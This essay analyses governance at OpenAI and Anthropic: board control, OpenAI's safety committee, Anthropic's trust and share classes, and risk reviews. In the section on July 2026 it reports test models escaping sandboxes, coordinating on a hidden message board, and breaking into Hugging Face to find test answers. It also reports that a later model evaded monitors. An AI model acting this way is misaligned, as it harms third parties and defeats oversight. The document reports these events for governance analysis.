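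The profit cap is gone, so investors keep their share of any profit, however large. The cap had been too high to restrain them much, so the public mainly lost from its removal, because the nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the cap. In return, the nonprofit Foundation got a much larger ordinary stake and a warrant that will give it extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of extra shares or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot work out whether the exchange was fair.

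Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant rewards speed. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal, so a tenfold rise would take it to about $5 trillion. The Foundation is supposed to stop dangerous releases, but even without the warrant it would be one of the largest losers if it did. A delay that took $100 billion off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $26 billion.

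The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove any of them (paragraph 2). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors (paragraph 7).

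Investors have one way to push back, which is that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director. But shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. If votes follow ownership, these shareholders hold 74% of the votes, so they would need about nine-tenths of those votes to remove a director without the Foundation's support. They cannot remove the Foundation's own directors, which is the kind of gap that worries Fried and Reiter.

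Paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. It does not require the attorney general's permission, so Bonta or a successor would have three weeks to find grounds for going to court.

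### A duty to consider only the mission

Paragraph 8 matters most for risk. It requires the company's charter to include a rule that directors, on safety and security issues, consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's directors would therefore violate the charter if they ranked safety below revenue, unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

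Much depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Releasing a new model surely counts. It is less clear whether the term covers a contract with the Pentagon, a cut in the budget for monitoring or a decision to lobby against a safety law, which, according to Not For Private Gain, the clause probably leaves out.

The mission also differs from safety. A director may sincerely believe that humanity will benefit most if OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals, and paragraph 8 allows that director to vote for a risky release. The paragraph excludes investors' financial interests from the decision, but not ambition. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that critics objected for the same reason when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The legal effect of that change is probably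 small, because paragraph 3 ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, whatever wording OpenAI uses elsewhere.

Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival therefore remains on OpenAI's website, even though the April 2026 principles omit it. The promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

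The attorney general can enforce these terms in a San Francisco court (paragraph 24). Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and some Foundation directors twice a year (paragraph 18). The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Not For Private Gain expected these terms to produce more supervision in practice than the old structure had, even though the nonprofit now controls less, because officials previously had the power to ask questions but no schedule for doing so.

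### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board and had four members when the deal closed, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. It oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. Paragraph 9 gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. Under paragraph 11, it can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which is public.

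Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paragraph 10 bars the chair from the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings and receive the information its directors receive. This right is sensible, but if executives misinform the directors about safety reviews, as Altman allegedly did before his dismissal, Kolter will get the same wrong information.

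Management makes the day-to-day decisions. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk. He and his colleagues appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. The SSC "can review decisions", and the board can reverse them.

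On paper, Altman decides and the committee can object under the framework, whereas the memorandum gives the committee a right of approval. Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit, suggests that the committee does review models before release. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its "final review". Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he also said nobody had pushed back.

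That is the best evidence that the committee has real power. The evidence is hard to weigh because nobody has disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. Altman's reason for not pushing back could be that he respects the committee, or that it has never asked for anything he strongly objected to. Still, delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because employees and Microsoft lose little if a model comes out a month late and have no reason to revolt.

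The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation the people and services it reasonably requests, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, it is probably because the Foundation has not insisted on them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though it can veto releases.

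### Two boards, nearly the same people

When the deal closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but both also joined the company's board, so neither counted. The Foundation met the requirement on 9 September, less than two months before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

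Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. As Foundation directors, they decide whether to remove company directors, including themselves. Paragraph 21 requires them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

An advantage of the overlap is that the directors know more about the company than a separate board would. Only one of them, Altman, is now an OpenAI executive, down from three in 2023. But most of the directors have business interests close to OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten who were serving before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Nubank and BNY are customers. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

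Altman's own investments have drawn more attention. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades the company on its promises, values his stakes in about nine firms that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions about companies he had invested in, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*.

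### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

There had been warnings for two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to 12 May, when an agent (one running copy of a model, with its own task) left a note for other agents on a shared internal server. Agents came to use the server as a message board, where they shared ways of reaching the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests but advised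 that stopping them "was not required". In early July the agents crashed the server. OpenAI repaired it, incidentally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests within days.

The agents soon built a new message board. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own models were responsible.

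OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but had not turned the software on for these tests. The company later estimated that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The SSC had authority over these matters, since its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, but very little is on record about its role. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", but OpenAI's public summary of the findings does not mention the committee. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to establish whether the committee's members knew about the message board, the earlier escapes or the decision to restart the tests.

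The committee's part-time directors probably did not know about the message board, since OpenAI says even the leaders who handled the July crash were unaware of it. If so, the committee's veto was useless because nothing reached the directors for them to block. The committee also had the awkward job of overseeing a review of a failure that may have been partly its own. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately, but they examined why the models misbehaved, not how the directors had supervised the tests.

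OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is decent evidence that the company will give up some speed for safety once an accident has happened and the public is paying attention.

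Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists an investigation by the California attorney general's office and demands for documents that the Federal Trade Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, six weeks after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released it two days after the announcement as GPT-6 Astra.

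The case for releasing Astra rested on better behaviour and stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that set traps for models working on the hardest problems from the July evaluation. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

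However, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, which OpenAI had made one of its main defences after July, it sometimes succeeded. It was hard to judge whether Astra's better behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility, and a committee free of commercial motives exists to make such judgements. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions the SSC, so the public does not know whether the committee approved the release, attached conditions or asked for changes.

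The *Preparedness Framework* was of limited help. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it had not done so when it announced Astra's rating. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was therefore improvising its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

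OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, but California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. Not For Private Gain interprets the newer framework as narrower than the older one. For example, it mostly covers models in use outside the company, whereas the July break-in began in internal tests.

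Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was finished, but OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Some of the people closest to this work have lost confidence in the company. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the break-in. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

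### What the Musk verdict settled

Musk's suit was the most direct legal challenge to the restructuring. He accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching itself unjustly, and sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. The jury found against him in May 2026.

The verdict did not establish that OpenAI keeps its promises to the attorneys general. The memorandum binds only OpenAI and California, and under paragraph 23 it does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation. Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed as a charity that had taken his money, and it ended two months before the break-in. For AI governance, the trial's evidence was probably more valuable than its result, since the public would not otherwise have Kolter's account of the two delays or Taylor's description of the Foundation.

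### Critics and defenders

Defenders of the settlement compare it with the plan it replaced. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who fought the first plan, takes a similar view. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with him by describing the outcome as going "a fair way towards protecting the original mission". Neither is a friend of the company, so their judgement is more persuasive than Taylor's claim that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

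Defenders of the nonprofit's control now have a stronger case in one respect. When the deal closed, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 was surely a failed attempt to do so, and Kolter has since testified to two formal delays.

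The *OpenAI Report Card* makes the sharpest version of the critics' case. It accepts that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but argues that directors who serve on both boards cannot put the mission first on one while seeking a higher valuation on the other. Some of its charges are imprecise. It blames OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account this took about two years, and the company broke up the first two in 2024, before the restructuring. The point about the boards is much harder to answer. Aprill, who prefers these terms to the earlier ones, said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

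Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. The settlement is much better than the December 2024 plan, but it still relies on directors with divided loyalties to use their powers against their own company. The most informative event would be a refusal by the committee to allow something very lucrative that Altman strongly wanted, but no such refusal has yet occurred in public.

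### The Foundation's money and a stock market listing

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, a total of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the new shares for only two months and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash.

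In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain points out that this is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, then worth around $200 billion, and that a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI risks, but set no timetable when it made the promise. It hired its first full-time employees only in March and still had no chief executive in September. Lack of money does not explain why the SSC has no known staff of its own.

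A listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell. In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general had already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to scrutinise Altman's business dealings before the listing. OpenAI also has to show investors growth. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and EconoTimes reported that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

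After a listing, new shareholders would not choose the directors unless the Foundation agreed. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over a failure to balance profit with the public benefit. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March, an investor needs about $17 billion of stock to bring such a suit while the company is private, but would need only $2 million after a listing. Investors could sue if they think OpenAI neglects the public, or if they think it neglects them, except on safety, where the charter forbids directors to consider investors' financial interests.

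## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and stock market listing

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. In an offering that closed on 20 November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at that price. The buyers acquired a share of future profits but hardly any influence, because a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders control most of the votes on everything else.

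Anthropic set up the trust to protect its mission from investors. The founders' votes, which came later, make it harder to tell what the trustees could do in a serious disagreement with the people who run the company.

### Why the founders wanted more than a PBC

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), which allows directors to weigh the public's interests, but its founders doubted that this would be enough because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that PBC status "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

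Anthropic's argument was based on externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public cannot charge the company for the dangers it imposes on them. Anthropic expected AI to affect outsiders more than any earlier technology had, and thought that laws and social norms had not yet adapted.

Anthropic responded by creating a shareholder with different interests, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust has places for five trustees, who own no stock in the company. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only important right is to elect and remove some of the directors. The board then had five seats. The trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving it a majority within four years. Recent investors received their own seat at the same time.

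Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events, not to interfere in ordinary business. They would, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders tested future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need, though the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' secrets. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. If the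 trustees neglect their purpose, the company can take them to court, as can shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the general public, for whose benefit the trust exists, does not have this right.

The trustees could change their powers by agreement with the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust grew more powerful. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, while critics of such provisions call them kill switches. Fried and Reiter like the arrangement because they worry about guardians whom nobody can remove.

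For about three years, outsiders could not read the trust agreement and did not know how large that majority had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Four days before the company filed for its listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic attached the trust's and the founders' agreements to the filing of 26 October 2026.

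### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, sets out the rights of the listed company's five classes of stock. In the table, the "general vote" means shareholder votes on everything except the directors whom the trust elects.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
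| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' single Class F share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders would keep control even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's votes could matter. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them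 for 90 days.

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the trust fills the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to a majority to February 2026. But one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval and can be put to a vote of the employees, who received Class E shares for such votes. If the employees object, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats. Employees who leave to work for a competitor lose these shares and so can't vote.

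Anthropic also put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, which may give money to charities or directly to people whom AI has harmed. If the board agrees, the fund can receive another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund has no votes. It belongs entirely to the company, so the trust, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no wealth that would shrink if it delayed a product.

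### The people in the seats

The trustees in November 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Another of the five was the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since its members have run large institutions and handled crises, but none has made a career of studying how AI systems fail.

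Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. The vacancy arose in August, when he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent because they own no equity and are separate from management, and a trustee who might want an executive job there has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would be a simple way to address this conflict.

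The trust has also been slow to use its main power, which is choosing directors. Jay Kreps, a director it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, so for at least four months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

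### Who can now end the trust

The trustees can still be overridden after the listing, but no longer by investors alone. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Outside investors have lost this power because the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, so no majority can form against the founders' share. Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a seventh of that class, which brings them to about 57% of the general vote. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. If a change to the trust required two-thirds of the general vote, the founders would need only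 about another ten percentage points.

The kill switch was meant to protect investors from trustees who went too far, but it now mostly protects the founders and staff. Fried and Reiter's case for it assumed that its holders would have money at stake and would object to decisions that destroyed the company's value. Founders and employees do have a great deal of money at stake, but they also make the decisions the trustees are supposed to check.

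The September 2026 charter, as described in the post by loops, gives the trust some protection, because nobody could turn its Class T stock into ordinary shares without its consent and the stock has no expiry date. Anthropic has still planned for the trust's disappearance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have a duty to balance several interests, but no independent body would choose them.

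### A release the trustees oppose

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can give advice and choose directors.

They would first have to learn of the plan in time. Before the listing, the company had to notify them if it was going to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or if a majority of its shares was about to change hands. An ordinary product launch is neither, so they might have to rely on their right to ask questions, or on directors who kept them informed.

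If all four directors chosen by the trust share the trustees' worry, the board votes four to three against the release. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to reverse the decision, because shareholders do not vote on product launches. The board can dismiss a chief executive who disobeys. The trustees do not need to do anything more, because they have already chosen directors who agree with them.

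The trust's position is harder if one of the four directors it appointed sides with the founders. Directors must use their own judgement rather than act as the trustees' delegates. The trust can remove the dissenting director and appoint another, and the founders cannot use the general vote to stop the removal. But if employees can contest that seat, they may reject the replacement. The board would be tied while the seat was empty, and the founders would win if the chief executive still had the casting vote.

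They could also win by acting first, since a launch takes days and the trust has recently taken months to find and seat a director. If the quarrel became public, employees would have to choose sides, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Anthropic's staff now have formal votes as well as the option of leaving. Most of them own ordinary shares, whose price they can check every day on Nasdaq, and they would lose money if a long delay sank the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about employees in this position. But many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and a vote would let them support the trustees without resigning.

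The trustees therefore win if their directors already agree with them, but probably lose if they have to replace a director against the wishes of both founders and staff.

### A takeover offer

A bidder could not take over Anthropic against its leaders' wishes. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors, because the founders' share would fill three seats and the trust the other four.

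A friendly merger needs approval from the board and then from the shareholders. The trust's directors can refuse it at the board stage, and since the MPower ruling they need not accept an offer merely because the price is high. If they approve it, the founders can still vote it down as shareholders. Ordinary investors cannot prevent a sale, but they also cannot force one, however willing they are to sell, and this makes the arrangement a strong defence against the kind of amoral drift that begins with a rich bidder.

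The defence is weakest when the founders want to sell. The trustees' directors would vote no, and the founders would then need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees with shares would have a reason to help, because a bid well above the market price would make them richer. The founders' pledges reduce their temptation to sell but do not remove it. At $83 each, a founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% would still keep about $4 billion. The trustees would be the only people involved with nothing to gain from the sale.

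Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms. Public investors would then have most of the general vote, but they would need several years to replace the directors elected by that vote. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

### Mythos, Fable and the cost of waiting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of breaking into software that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

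Amodei later cited this decision as one that showed Anthropic's willingness to put safety first. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said the company held Mythos back for four months. The April announcement came only about two months before the June release, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date. The founders also cite Mythos in their letter to investors, where they reserve the right to move more slowly than they could, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

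This is good evidence that the founders will give up some revenue for safety, because paying customers wanted the model and rivals were close behind. It is much weaker evidence about the trust, because the founders favoured caution and no one had to overrule them. Neither the board nor the trustees are publicly known to have demanded the restriction in April or approved its end in June. When Fable 5 came out, the trust's directors held no more than three of the six occupied seats.

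Revisions to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, suggest otherwise. The policy once committed the company to stop developing models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3, published early in 2026, replaced this promise with nonbinding roadmaps. Anthropic changed the policy again before August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help people develop new biological or chemical weapons.

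Anthropic may have had good reasons for dropping its promise to halt. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and a policy written years earlier may fit current models badly. But the change removed the one commitment that would have forced the company to stop when stopping was expensive. This decision especially called for a body with no financial stake to give its view in public, yet the trustees are not known to have objected. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is much harder to amend than the policy, but it is so broad that the company's leaders can reconcile it with either version.

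The prospectus takes a similar position. Mowshowitz reads it as a statement that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. The founders' letter, in which they promise to accept a competitive disadvantage, sounds more cautious. The two documents are consistent if the founders mean that they will delay a particular model for some months, as with Mythos, but will not stop competing.

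A prospectus is unlikely to contain bold promises, because investors can sue over misleading ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. If so, the listing has already affected how Anthropic talks about risk, though not necessarily how it acts.

### What METR found

Directors who want to judge a model's dangers depend largely on the company's own analysis, of which the August risk report is the fullest example. Its longest chapter covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and argues in steps that the risk of catastrophe is low. According to the chapter, the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and the misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that tests have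 missed, is judged "very unlikely". The chapter also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong. It includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was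 weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing will weaken with each more capable model. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the board will need much better evidence about safeguards before it can approve models without those limits. The review also reflects well on Anthropic, which let outsiders see embarrassing material and publish a critical opinion. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has published nothing comparable.

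METR has no power over Anthropic, but the trustees and directors could act on its review. The trust can ask for the withheld examples and choose directors who insist on better monitoring. The board has a safety and risk committee for such questions. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both apparently chosen by the trust. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before release, but neither man is an AI specialist, so outside reviews like METR's are probably more useful to them than to a committee of researchers.

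### Commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company can meet them only if it continues to grow very quickly.

The immediate pressure is much lower than that figure suggests. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before then. Anthropic could therefore delay a model for several months without running short of cash as MPower did. A pause of two or three years would be harder to afford, because the company orders computing power long before it needs it and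 would have to pay for chips that earned nothing.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the listing, before the banks bought their extra shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and two other companies bought $26 billion of stock in the private sale. All these shares are Class N and carry no vote on general matters, so any influence would have to come from contracts.

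According to Rijo, Google can make part of its funding depend on whether Anthropic reaches revenue targets. A delay that reduced revenue could therefore also reduce Anthropic's funding. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion to cover the rent on equipment that it supplies. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At the lower rate, an unpaid debt would double in about eight years.

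Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic. The company is also less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, when Microsoft alone could have stopped most of OpenAI's work. Now that the listing is complete, the $10 billion that Google may still provide is small compared with the cash Anthropic already has. The greater pressure probably comes from Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, because the directors can see, without any threat from suppliers, that the company could not pay for it if it slowed down.

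### Investors, trustees and founders

The complaint that investors have no voice is accurate, and Anthropic is open about this. It is less clear whether they need protection. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. Strong companies may find it easier to impose multiple share classes, so the data do not show that founder control causes good results, but they do suggest that buyers of these shares have not, on average, made a bad deal.

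The listing also made it easier for investors to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, by cutting the stock they need for such a suit from about $19 billion, at the May 2026 valuation, to $2 million. An investor could sue the directors for being too cautious as easily as for being reckless, because Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, must weigh investors' interests even on questions of safety.

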